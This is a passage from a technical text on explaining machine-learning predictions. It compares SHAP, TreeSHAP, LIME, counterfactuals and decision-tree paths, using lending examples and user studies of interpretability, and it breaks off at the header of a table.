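The formula for SHAP values sums over all groups of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. A model with 14 features has 16,384 groups, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but sets how much each group counts in the fit so that using all the groups would give the exact Shapley values. With four features, each group of one or three counts twice as much as a group of two. The estimates still vary from run to run, although the program can force them to add up to the right total.

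Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) removed the sampling error for random forests and boosted trees in *Explainable AI for Trees*. A path through one tree explains little about an ensemble of hundreds, but Shapley values for the separate trees can be added up. Their TreeSHAP algorithm follows the branches of each tree while keeping track of the feature groups. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, however many features the data contain. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations of their kidney-disease data, which have 333 features.

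TreeSHAP has two exact versions, which handle missing feature values differently. The path-dependent version needs no separate background data. When a tree tests a feature whose value is missing, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The interventional version fills in the missing values from background data, as in the loan example.

Filom and colleagues showed that the path-dependent version can give different explanations for models that behave identically. They built two small trees that test the same two features in a different order but give the same output for every input. The table shows the SHAP values for a region containing 27 per cent of the data, where both trees output 1 and the baseline is 1.74.

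| Version of TreeSHAP | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Each row adds up to −0.74, as it should, but the path-dependent version ranks the features differently for the two trees. Both trees separate the training data about equally well, so a training program could easily have produced either. With the path-dependent version, the main reason given in a refusal letter could therefore depend on which tree the program happened to build.

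The interventional version avoids this problem, but its values are exact only for the background sample it uses. According to Filom and colleagues, the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background cases. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the sample size, so going from 100 cases to 1,000 reduces the typical error to about a third.

Interventional SHAP mixes the values of different people, which can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Conditional SHAP avoids these combinations by drawing the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant. But it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use. Filom and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A lender who wants to know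 whether the model uses postcodes needs interventional values, because the conditional value for a postcode could be large even if the model doesn't use it.

### Counterfactuals and surrogate trees

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as "with a debt below £5,000, you would have received the loan". A search program looks for the nearest input with a different outcome. The lender can confirm the statement by running the black box on the changed application. But there may be many such changes, and some may be impossible for the applicant to make. In the earlier example, the applicant could escape the high-risk group by raising their income or by reducing their debt. If the program reports only one of these options, the applicant does not learn about the other from the explanation.

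A surrogate tree is an ordinary decision tree that imitates the whole black-box model. The programmer trains it on the black box's predictions and measures its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the black box's, on new cases. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here, because even a tree with high fidelity may arrive at the same predictions in a different way.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
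|---|---|---|
| LIME | A close fit to the black box's outputs on the weighted samples, if the measured error is small | Which neighbourhood to use |
| Kernel SHAP | Values that add up to the prediction minus the baseline | Sampling error and the choice of background data |
| TreeSHAP | The same total, with no sampling error for the chosen version | Which version and which background data to use |
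| Counterfactual | The changed input really does get the other decision | Whether the change is possible and what other changes would work |
| Surrogate tree | Only the fidelity that the programmer has measured | The black box's reasons, even where the two agree |

### Predicting what the model would do

A positive SHAP value does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail completely. The problem already appears in a model with one feature, whose SHAP value is the output minus the average output. If a black box that uses only income gives an applicant a default probability of 0.3, and the average is also 0.3, the SHAP value is zero whether the output is flat, rising steeply or falling steeply around the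 applicant's income.

Their theorem covers methods whose values add up to the prediction minus the baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a line from a baseline input to the actual one. If the range of possible models is wide enough, someone who uses the values to decide between two descriptions of the model near an input will, in the worst case, do no better than guessing. For example, they may be unable to tell whether the output rises or falls with income, because models that behave in opposite ways can have the same SHAP values.

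A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test examples. They changed individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range, measured how the output responded, and checked whether the explanations predicted the response. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and another was to predict whether the feature had much effect.

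SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and the plain slope of the output did much better on some tabular tasks, probably because those tasks involve small changes near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. These experiments are strong evidence against using SHAP values as advice on what to change. They do not cover boosted trees, but TreeSHAP would not remove the problem, because exact SHAP values can mislead in the same way, as in the loan example.

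Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about a model, then running it on inputs chosen to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects an X-ray classifier. If the output changes no faster than the input, this test would detect more than 90 per cent of the models in which a 5 per cent change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. By the same formula, checking a single feature takes five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing is practical for checking whether a smaller loan would help, but not for checking every possible combination of changes.

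*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the failure is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because single-feature values cannot represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes crediting groups of features instead. In the loan example, the group "low income and high debt" would get the full 0.45, which is closer to the rule the black box uses. But someone still has to find the right groups, and a model with 30 features has over a billion possible groups.

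### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a feature that played no part in a decision. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of values that fixes the decision, whatever the other values are.

One of their examples has the same form as this lending rule. The lender approves large loans for homeowners and small loans for people with a good credit score. An applicant with a good score but no home asks for a large loan and is refused. The loan size and the lack of a home determine the refusal, so the credit score is irrelevant. In the table, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The middle column follows Huang and Marques-Silva in treating every combination of features as equally likely. The last column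 applies the same formula to a more uneven set of customers, with the three features still independent.

| | All combinations equally likely | 20% large loans, 20% homeowners, 30% good scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline approval rate | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Large loan | −0.250 | −0.44 |
| No home | −0.375 | −0.12 |
| Good credit score | +0.125 | +0.28 |

The credit score gets a positive value in both columns because it would have helped if the loan had been small. In the last column, its value is more than twice the size of the value for not owning a home, although only not owning a home affected the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no models with any number of features.

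The credit score's Shapley value of +0.28 could be defended as a measure of how much a good score raises the chance of approval before the size of the loan is known. A refusal letter that listed only negative values would also leave the score out. But many developers rank features by the size of their values, and they would conclude that the credit score matters more than home ownership for this refusal.

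Huang and Marques-Silva propose a corrected measure that lists all the minimal explanations and scores each feature by its part in them, so irrelevant features always get zero. However, finding every minimal explanation for a complex model takes a lot of computation. They also argue that any version of Shapley values that always gives irrelevant features zero is likely to be slow to compute, even for a restricted class of logical circuits that includes decision trees.

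They also found that, on models for which they could calculate exact values, the feature rankings from the standard SHAP software almost never matched the exact rankings. TreeSHAP solves this problem for tree ensembles but not for neural networks such as TabPFN, so a lender who wants the highest accuracy usually has to rely on estimates.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists were less concerned about the exact importance values than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

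Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the slope of the model's output. For a neural network that predicted re-arrest risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was greater for a loan data set with 20 features and for news articles, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top words. Disagreement for neural networks was also similar to or greater than that for logistic regression, so the methods seem to agree least on complex models, which most need explaining.

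On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the input, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001. Agreement may therefore depend as much on the size of the units being ranked as on the method.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the first loan example, a tiny change in income has no effect on the output, so a slope-based method gives income a score of 0. Income's SHAP value is 0.15 or 0.30, depending on the branch, and moving the applicant out of the low-income group would lower the risk by 0.5. All these figures are correct, but a data scientist who has not decided which one is needed can pick whichever explanation looks best.

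*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods give more similar results. But this changes the model, and two methods can still agree on a misleading explanation.

### Models built to look fair

A regulator may want to use post-hoc explanations to check whether a company's model discriminates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest company could defeat such a check. They built classifiers that based their decisions on race or gender, but LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for them. They demonstrated this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The tools are vulnerable because they rely on artificial inputs, and a model's outputs on those inputs may not reflect how it treats real people.

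This finding means that a harmless-looking explanation is poor evidence when the company has a reason to mislead, though not that explanations of honestly trained models usually hide bias. A regulator can get better evidence by comparing the model's decisions for real applicants of different races or genders, or by demanding access to the model itself. With access to an ensemble's trees, a regulator could also run path-dependent TreeSHAP, which does not use artificial inputs, although its values have the other faults described above.

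### Where the methods have proved useful

When developers use explanations to look for faults, an explanation only has to suggest something worth checking. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

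Accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on ordinary web pages, which confirmed the problem. A second classifier, trained after many such words were removed, reached 69.0 per cent on the web pages, although it was less accurate on the original posts (88.6 per cent). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original posts would therefore have picked the worse classifier. The theoretical objections do not undermine this result, because the test on web pages would have exposed a misleading explanation from LIME, but a refused applicant cannot run a test like this.

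Lundberg and colleagues also applied TreeSHAP to a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take, and identified which of its 2,185 features were making the predictions worse over time. Here the values describe how features contribute to the model's error, which the hospital can check against its records.

They also argue that an accurate black box with good explanations can be more informative than a simple model that fits badly. In a simulation, the risk of death depended only on age and body mass index. As the true effect of body mass index became more curved, a linear model gave more and more weight to features that had no effect, even when its test accuracy matched that of boosted trees. This is a good argument against fitting a linear model to curved data, but it applies less to decision trees and generalised additive models, which people can also read and which can fit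 curves.

### Training the black box for shorter explanations

Penalty terms can also simplify a black box's SHAP values, much as they simplify the gates of a soft tree. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) added two penalties to LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. The first is the entropy of each prediction's absolute SHAP values, scaled to sum to 1, which favours explanations with a few dominant features. The second measures how much SHAP values differ between cases and should make explanations more stable.

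Saadallah tested the method on five regression and five classification data sets. The table shows the averages for the classification data.

| | Standard LightGBM | With SHAP penalties |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9592 | 0.9641 |
| Entropy of SHAP values | 1.826 | 1.654 |
| Share of importance in the top features | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.8647 | 0.8604 |

The entropy penalty modestly reduced the entropy of the feature importances, from 1.826 to 1.654. This is about the same as spreading the importance evenly over 5.2 features instead of 6.2. Accuracy did not fall. Stability was slightly lower with the penalties than without them, and it also fell on the regression data, from 0.64 to 0.63.

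The formula for the stability penalty may explain part of this. Saadallah describes it as comparing similar cases, but the printed version compares every pair of cases equally. It therefore penalizes different explanations for a student and a pensioner as much as for two similar students. Even if such a penalty worked, it would only shorten the list of SHAP values, and the prediction would still come from a large ensemble that nobody can follow.

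### A soft tree as the explanation

Other researchers have tried to improve the simple model inside LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 15 versions of the method, most of which still fit some kind of weighted sum. The paper's own version, NDT-LIME, fits a neural decision tree, a kind of soft tree. It first trains an ordinary decision tree on the artificial samples around the applicant and rewrites that tree as a small neural network. It then replaces the hard splits with soft ones and adjusts them by gradient descent to match the black box more closely, giving the most weight to samples near the applicant.

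A soft tree built from an ordinary tree starts with sensible splits, which avoids some of the training problems of soft trees that start from random weights. A tree can also represent a combination such as "low income and high debt", which a weighted sum cannot. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure fidelity as the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the local model reproduces, and report consistent improvements over the usual local models on several tabular data sets.

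The argument for the local soft tree's readability is that a person can trace the path from the root to a leaf. But the fidelity score measures the tree's blended output, so a fair test would harden the tree first and then measure the fidelity of the path that the applicant sees.

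## Setting the tree's explanation beside a post-hoc one

A tree path and a set of Shapley values can both be exact explanations of the same prediction but involve different features. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a regular income (A = 1) and a clean credit record (B = 1). A hard tree for this rule can test A at the root and then B only if A is 1, or it can test them in the reverse order. Both trees make the same decision for every applicant.

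### One decision explained both ways

The table counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assumes that the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant (A, B) | Decision | Path if the tree tests A first | Path if the tree tests B first | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | A = 0 | B = 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | A = 0 | B = 1, A = 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
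| (1, 0) | 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | B = 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 1, A = 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The average approval rate is 0.25. For the applicant with neither an income nor a clean record, each feature accounts for half of the difference from this average, or −0.125.

The tree that tests A first refuses this applicant without using the credit record, so "no regular income" is an exact account of what that tree computed. The other tree's path, "no clean record", is just as exact. The reason the applicant receives depends on how the training program happened to arrange the tests. The interventional Shapley values are the same for both trees because they depend only on the model's outputs and on the background data, which have no effect on an applicant's path.

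The path can also mislead this applicant. If told only about the income, the applicant may find a job, reapply and be refused again because of the credit record. The Shapley values at least reflect both obstacles, but they do not show that the applicant has to remove both. If the lender required only one of the two, an applicant with neither would get −0.375 for each feature, which is three times as large, even though that applicant would have less to change.

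For the applicant who meets both conditions, the path and the Shapley values highlight the same features. The path also shows that meeting both conditions guarantees approval, whatever else is in the file.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a small study of how people divide credit between features. The 34 participants saw a tree of the same form as the loan rule, in which having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80. Most participants gave each symptom 30 points, as SHAP does. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree tested first, and a still smaller group gave more to cough. Some readers may therefore take the order of the tests as a sign of importance, although it does not affect the risk.

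According to the SHAP documentation, Shapley values are very hard to guess by looking at a large tree. A lender who wants to know how much each feature contributed on average would therefore need to calculate the values even for a readable tree.

### What a small hard tree adds

In Marton's small bank tree, an applicant without a loan needs a balance of at least 10,354.5 and an age above 26.5. Suppose a 24-year-old without a loan has a balance of 9,000. The path gives the exact threshold the applicant missed, whereas a Shapley value would give only the balance's contribution to the difference between this prediction and the average. But the path ends at the balance test, and the next test in the diagram shows that a higher balance would not be enough, because the applicant is also too young.

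*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) explains how a program can find all such changes. The program compares the applicant with every path that ends in a different decision, notes which features differ, and keeps the smallest sets. The list can't have more entries than there are such paths. In the bank tree, only one path ends in approval, so the only entry is balance and age together. A search for counterfactuals in a black box can find changes that work, but it usually can't establish that there are no others.

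A lender can also change decisions by editing the tree, as Moayyedi and Yang did when they added a test to the bridge rule, but not by editing a Shapley value.

A small tree also lets people look for faults in cases nobody has tried. Marton and colleagues did this in the grid world where the policy followed the wall instead of looking for the goal. They retrained on random layouts and printed the resulting tree as a short program with seven tests.

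Three of the program's eight outcomes are "move forward". Two of them come only after the program has found the goal in the square ahead or ruled out lava there. The third comes after it has found a wall two squares ahead, the goal diagonally ahead to the right, and no lava directly to the right. The program never checks for lava in the square ahead on that path, so it would walk into any lava there. This arrangement may never occur in the environment, but a reader can find the gap without running the program. Developers can combine SHAP values from many cases to see which features matter overall, but they could easily miss this gap if none of the cases contained that arrangement.

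### Checking every possible input

In a larger tree, a program can search for such gaps more reliably than a person. Paleja and colleagues show that it can verify a hard tree with single-feature splits in a time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features. They give the example of an engineer who needs a guarantee that a car never accelerates by more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within 5 metres. The check works as follows:

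1. Start at the root with a "box" that allows every feature to take any value.
2. At each test, cut the box at the threshold and pass one part to each branch. Every leaf ends up with its own box.
3. Keep the leaves whose boxes include a distance of less than 5 metres.
4. Compare the acceleration at each of those leaves with the limit.

If a leaf holds a linear formula instead of a constant, the program finds the formula's highest value by using the upper limit of every feature with a positive weight and the lower limit of every feature with a negative one. Suppose a leaf sets the acceleration to 2 + 0.3 × distance − 0.5 × speed, and its box allows distances from 0 to 5 and speeds from 0 to 10. The highest acceleration is 2 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.5, so this leaf is safe.

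The bank tree has only one leaf that approves an application, and that leaf's box requires an age above 26.5, so the lender knows that the tree will never approve anyone under 25. If a black box approved none of 10,000 young applicants in a test, that would be good evidence that it behaves the same way, but it would not rule out an exception.

The same boxes show how far the inputs could drift, for example through sensor errors, before the output left an acceptable range. Suppose an applicant has a standardised income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.9, and the nearest leaf with a different outcome requires an income above 0.5 and a debt below 0.4. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.5, so an error of up to 0.3 in each feature cannot change the decision, but errors of just over 0.5 in both can. Paleja and colleagues' printed formula uses the smaller gap where their definition requires the larger one, but this does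 not affect the speed of the check.

Paleja and colleagues describe verifying neural networks as NP-complete at best, so no known method is fast for every network. Forests are also difficult to verify. In a forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each, an input can in principle reach any of 8^100 combinations of leaves, so checking each tree's boxes separately is not enough. A soft tree that averages its leaves has no boxes with a fixed output.

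Verification covers only the property the engineer writes down and the values the model receives. If the car's sensor fails to detect a person, the guarantee does not apply.

### Paths with unnecessary conditions

A path may include conditions that the decision does not depend on. If the loan tree tests A first, an applicant with a regular income and a bad credit record follows the path A = 1, B = 0. The bad record alone guarantees the refusal, so the income is redundant. The income also has a Shapley value of +0.125. Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features therefore applies to many paths as well.

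Izza and colleagues measured how often paths in decision trees contain redundant features by training trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. In trees from Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, an average of 32.1 per cent of paths contained at least one redundant feature. In trees from the older program ITI, the average was 46.9 per cent. On a lending data set, 73 per cent of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree contained at least one.

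Choosing the smallest accurate tree does not prevent its paths from including redundant features. Izza and colleagues found redundant features on 55 to 75 per cent of the paths in "optimal sparse" trees published by other researchers. On one path, two of the five features were enough to determine the prediction.

For some rules, redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree that applies this rule exactly has a path that checks all ten and finds only the last one present. That path lists the nine absent signs too, although the present one is enough for a refusal.

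A program can easily remove redundant conditions from a path. It takes each feature on the path in turn, lets it take any value, and searches the tree for a reachable leaf with a different outcome. If there is none, the feature is unnecessary. For the path A = 1, B = 0, freeing A still leads only to refusals, so the program drops A, but freeing B makes approval possible, so it keeps B. Doing this for a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds with Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds with ITI.

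Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if "interpretable" means having succinct explanations. This is a fair criticism of using the raw path as the explanation, but it is too harsh on trees in general, because a program can shorten any path quickly and exactly. A programmer looking for an error still needs the full path, since it records every test the tree ran. A refusal letter should contain the shortened path, along with the changes that would lead to approval. Shortening a path cannot add an obstacle that was not on it, such as the bad credit record of the applicant with no income.

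### Splits and trees that are too complex to read

Marton compares a hard tree and a soft tree for the CartPole balancing task. The root of the hard tree tests whether s3 ≤ −0.800, where s3 is the speed at which the pole is turning. The root gate of the soft tree is

σ(−1.14s0 − 0.30s1 + 0.94s2 + 0.11s3 + 0.99)

Here s0 is the cart's position, s1 its velocity and s2 the pole's angle. Even the relative importance of the features is hard to judge from this formula. The position and the angle have similar weights, but in the task's usual units, the position can vary by 4.8 before the episode ends and the angle by only about 0.42. If the tree received the features in those units, the position could change the score by about 5.5 and the angle by only 0.4.

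The gate also divides its inputs softly. With all four features at zero, it outputs about 0.73, so a reader has to follow both branches and combine the leaves below them. To fit the soft tree into a diagram, Marton cut its depth to 4, which allows at most 15 gates. The evaluated tree had a depth of 7 and up to 127 gates, so the diagram does not explain the policy that earned the reported reward.

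The hard tree in the comparison has 59 nodes, so it is not small either. Marton observes that its main logic is near the top, where it tests the pole's angle and turning speed. Many of the lower tests check the cart's position, though the policy can solve the task without it.

An oblique split can be readable if it uses only two features. Upadhya and Cohen point out that people can see such a split as a line on a chart, as with the bridge rule. A split on three features has to be drawn as a plane in three dimensions, and one on four or more has no simple picture.

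Upadhya and Cohen also cite evidence that how well people understand a tree depends strongly on how deep its paths are and how many leaves it has. Repeated tests of the same feature also make a tree harder to read. If a path tests for an income above 20,000, then below 60,000, then above 35,000, the reader has to work out that the path covers incomes from 35,000 to 60,000. A program can merge these conditions for one applicant, but the whole diagram would still contain all three tests.

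A person with the diagram can trace a path of eight tests in a tree of any size, but hardly anyone could apply a tree with hundreds of tests from memory. For someone who wants to understand the whole model, a tree that large may be no better than a neural network. On CartPole, the trees of depth 8 that Marton distilled from a network averaged 315 nodes, while SYMPOL's averaged 39. A lender could use a tree of either size to explain a single decision, but could realistically hope to understand the whole model only with the smaller one.

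In very deep trees, even single decisions become hard to follow. Izza and colleagues tested one tree with 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60. One of its paths had a length of 48, although nine features were enough to guarantee the prediction. Penalties can make a tree smaller, but for a complex task such as classifying photographs, a tree small enough to remember would probably be too inaccurate to use.

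### When retraining changes the reason

A small change in the training data can also change the explanation. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants of each of the four kinds in the first example. A and B are then equally good tests for the root. Adding one applicant with an income and a bad credit record makes B slightly better for CART, while adding one with no income and a clean credit record makes A slightly better.

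Neither record changes any decision, but the applicant with no income and no clean record gets a different reason. The Shapley values barely change, because the model's outputs are the same and the background data differ by only one record in 4,001.

With real data, retraining usually changes some outputs as well, so the Shapley values change too. Random starting weights add further variation to soft trees, and Zeng and colleagues found that hardening can magnify it.

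A path still describes exactly how the tree in use reached its decision, even if next month's tree takes a different path. This instability matters more when people treat the path as a fact about the world. If half of the retrained trees test income first and half test the credit record first, the lender has no grounds for saying that income is the main cause of default. The lender can measure the problem by retraining the tree on, say, 100 random samples of the data and counting how often an applicant gets the same decision for a different reason.

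### When a soft tree has no single path

Suppose the lender replaces the two hard tests with soft gates that each output 0.9 when its feature is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. The model's output is now the product of the two gates' outputs.

| Applicant (A, B) | Hard tree's output | Soft tree's averaged output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.81 |

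If the tree tests A first, the most probable path for the applicant who has neither still includes only the income test, but a clean credit record would now raise the output from 0.01 to 0.09.

A reader can inspect the product when the tree has two gates, but not when it has 255 that each weigh many features. Paleja and colleagues write that trees with soft gates "are not interpretable" until someone converts them. The lender could calculate Shapley values for the soft tree's averaged output. For the applicant with both an income and a clean record, each of the two features would have a value of 0.28, and together they would account for the difference between the applicant's output of 0.81 and the average of 0.25.

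But these values are a post-hoc explanation, with all the faults of one. The usual TreeSHAP program relies on hard splits, so a lender using a soft tree with many features would probably have to estimate the values by sampling. A lender who accepts post-hoc explanations would generally do better with a boosted-tree model, which is often more accurate and works with TreeSHAP.

### Deciding whether a tree is interpretable

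Upadhya and Cohen list three properties that make a model readable: people can understand its parts separately, they can trace its decisions, and it has few features and components. A hard tree has the first two by design, but it has the third only if its size and number of features are limited. The table lists checks for a particular tree, based on these properties and the problems above.

| Requirement | How to check it | Example of a failure |
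|---|---|---|
| The tree in the diagram makes the decisions | Compare the diagram with the model that produced the published score, including its depth, pruning and read-out | A diagram of depth 4 for a soft tree that earned its score at depth 7 |
| Each case follows one path | Confirm that the splits are hard, or that the prediction comes from a single leaf | A soft tree that averages all its leaves |
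| The reader understands every test | Count the features in each split and ask what each one means outside the model | A gate that weighs four measurements in different units |
| The tree is small enough for its purpose | Count the tests on each path, the leaves and the repeated tests of one feature | A tree with 9,969 nodes |
| The stated reason is sufficient and contains nothing unnecessary | Remove redundant conditions and list the changes that would reverse the decision | Nine absent warning signs in a refusal letter, or an obstacle that the letter leaves out |
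| The reason is stable | Retrain on resampled data and count how often the reason changes while the decision does not | Two trees with identical outputs that give an applicant different reasons |

How strictly to apply these checks depends on the use. A lender who only has to explain individual refusals can accept a tree with 300 nodes if its paths are short, while a regulator who has to approve the whole model needs a much smaller one. Instability matters little to an engineer who verifies one fixed tree and never retrains it. In every case, though, the tree in the diagram must be the one that makes the decisions. Otherwise, the lender is offering a post-hoc explanation and should measure its fidelity.

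## Testing whether people understand the model better

A lender who wants to know whether loan officers understand a tree better than a black-box model explained with SHAP values has to test the officers, because counting the tree's splits and leaves does not show whether anyone understands it.

### Four things a test can measure

Researchers can ask loan officers to predict the model's output for new applicants, find its mistakes, make lending decisions with its help, or say how clear it seems. Officers may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

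Anyone who can compare numbers can predict the output of a small hard tree. An officer could do it perfectly even if the features had meaningless names, and still not know where the tree is likely to be wrong. When the explanation is a set of SHAP values, an officer who sees the values for an applicant can work out the model's output by adding them to the baseline, so a fair test has to hide them.

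Better decisions depend on knowing when to overrule the model. If an officer overrules ten yes-or-no predictions, accuracy rises only if more than five of them were wrong.

Ratings of clarity are the easiest to collect. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) argues that they show only users' opinions, not how well an explanation works in practice. For example, *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (2023) asked 20 people to compare explanations of a model that grades bananas. Eighty per cent said their preferred explanation would improve their trust in the model, but this does not show that they could predict its output or find its errors.

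### Trees against networks worked out by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for the CartPole balancing task: a hardened soft tree, a decision list (a tree in which one branch of every test leads directly to a decision) and a small neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished both faster (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were correct, so the results cover only time and perceived clarity.

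The tree in the study had earned an average reward of 499.5 out of 500. The network was a version of the one that had earned 500, with weights that Silva and colleagues had simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. People who saw the original network afterwards said they would have given up on it.

But neither version had activation functions, the nonlinear steps that normally separate a network's layers. Without them, a network that chooses between two actions only compares two weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single oblique split on CartPole's four features. Even the original might have looked manageable if it had been written as one formula.

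Paleja and colleagues did measure accuracy. They showed 34 people an ICCT (their tree with hard splits), a written paragraph with the same kind of rules, and a neural network. Each model drove a simulated car, and people calculated its two outputs in three situations, giving six answers per model. Participants got more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001).

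The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure, so the advantage does not seem to depend on the diagram. Participants did not improve with practice, and were fastest and most accurate in the first situation, perhaps because they grew tired or because the early situations involved fewer cars.

Both studies show that people can run a small tree by hand more easily than a network, but nobody uses a network that way. Neither study showed any group a network with a post-hoc explanation, so neither tests whether a tree is easier to understand than an explained black box.

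### Playing alongside a tree

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, measured how well people performed with a tree. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with an AI partner, four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could look at the partner's tree between rounds, while another had the same partner but never saw the tree. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

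The trees had only two or three leaves after pruning, so players may have learned the partner's habits just by playing. Each group also had only ten people. With groups that small, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it, but only in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. In both kitchens, a group with a neural-network partner outscored both groups with an unchanging tree, but the network was already the stronger player. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points compared with the tree's 315 in one kitchen, and 295 compared with 171 in the other. We therefore can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of skill in this comparison.

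### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided that problem by showing everyone the same predictions. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights (the clear model), while others saw only its predictions (the black box).

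In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model. The rule was easy to remember, since each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. The clear eight-feature model was harder to predict than any other, including the black boxes. That comparison was not planned in advance, but the second experiment gave the same result.

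*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found in a study of 1,000 people that participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run a model rose. Soft trees with gates that each use many features may therefore be hard for people to follow. A path through eight single-feature splits takes eight comparisons. If each gate weighs 14 features, as in the intensive-care trees, a path of the same length takes 112 multiplications as well as the additions.

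Participants in the first experiment did not follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in the clear model (0.25 points more on a five-point scale). They would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted its predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would notice a serious error by including an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The table shows how much less people corrected this price when they could see the model's weights. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

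| Experiment | People compared | Gap between clear model and black box |
|---|---|---|
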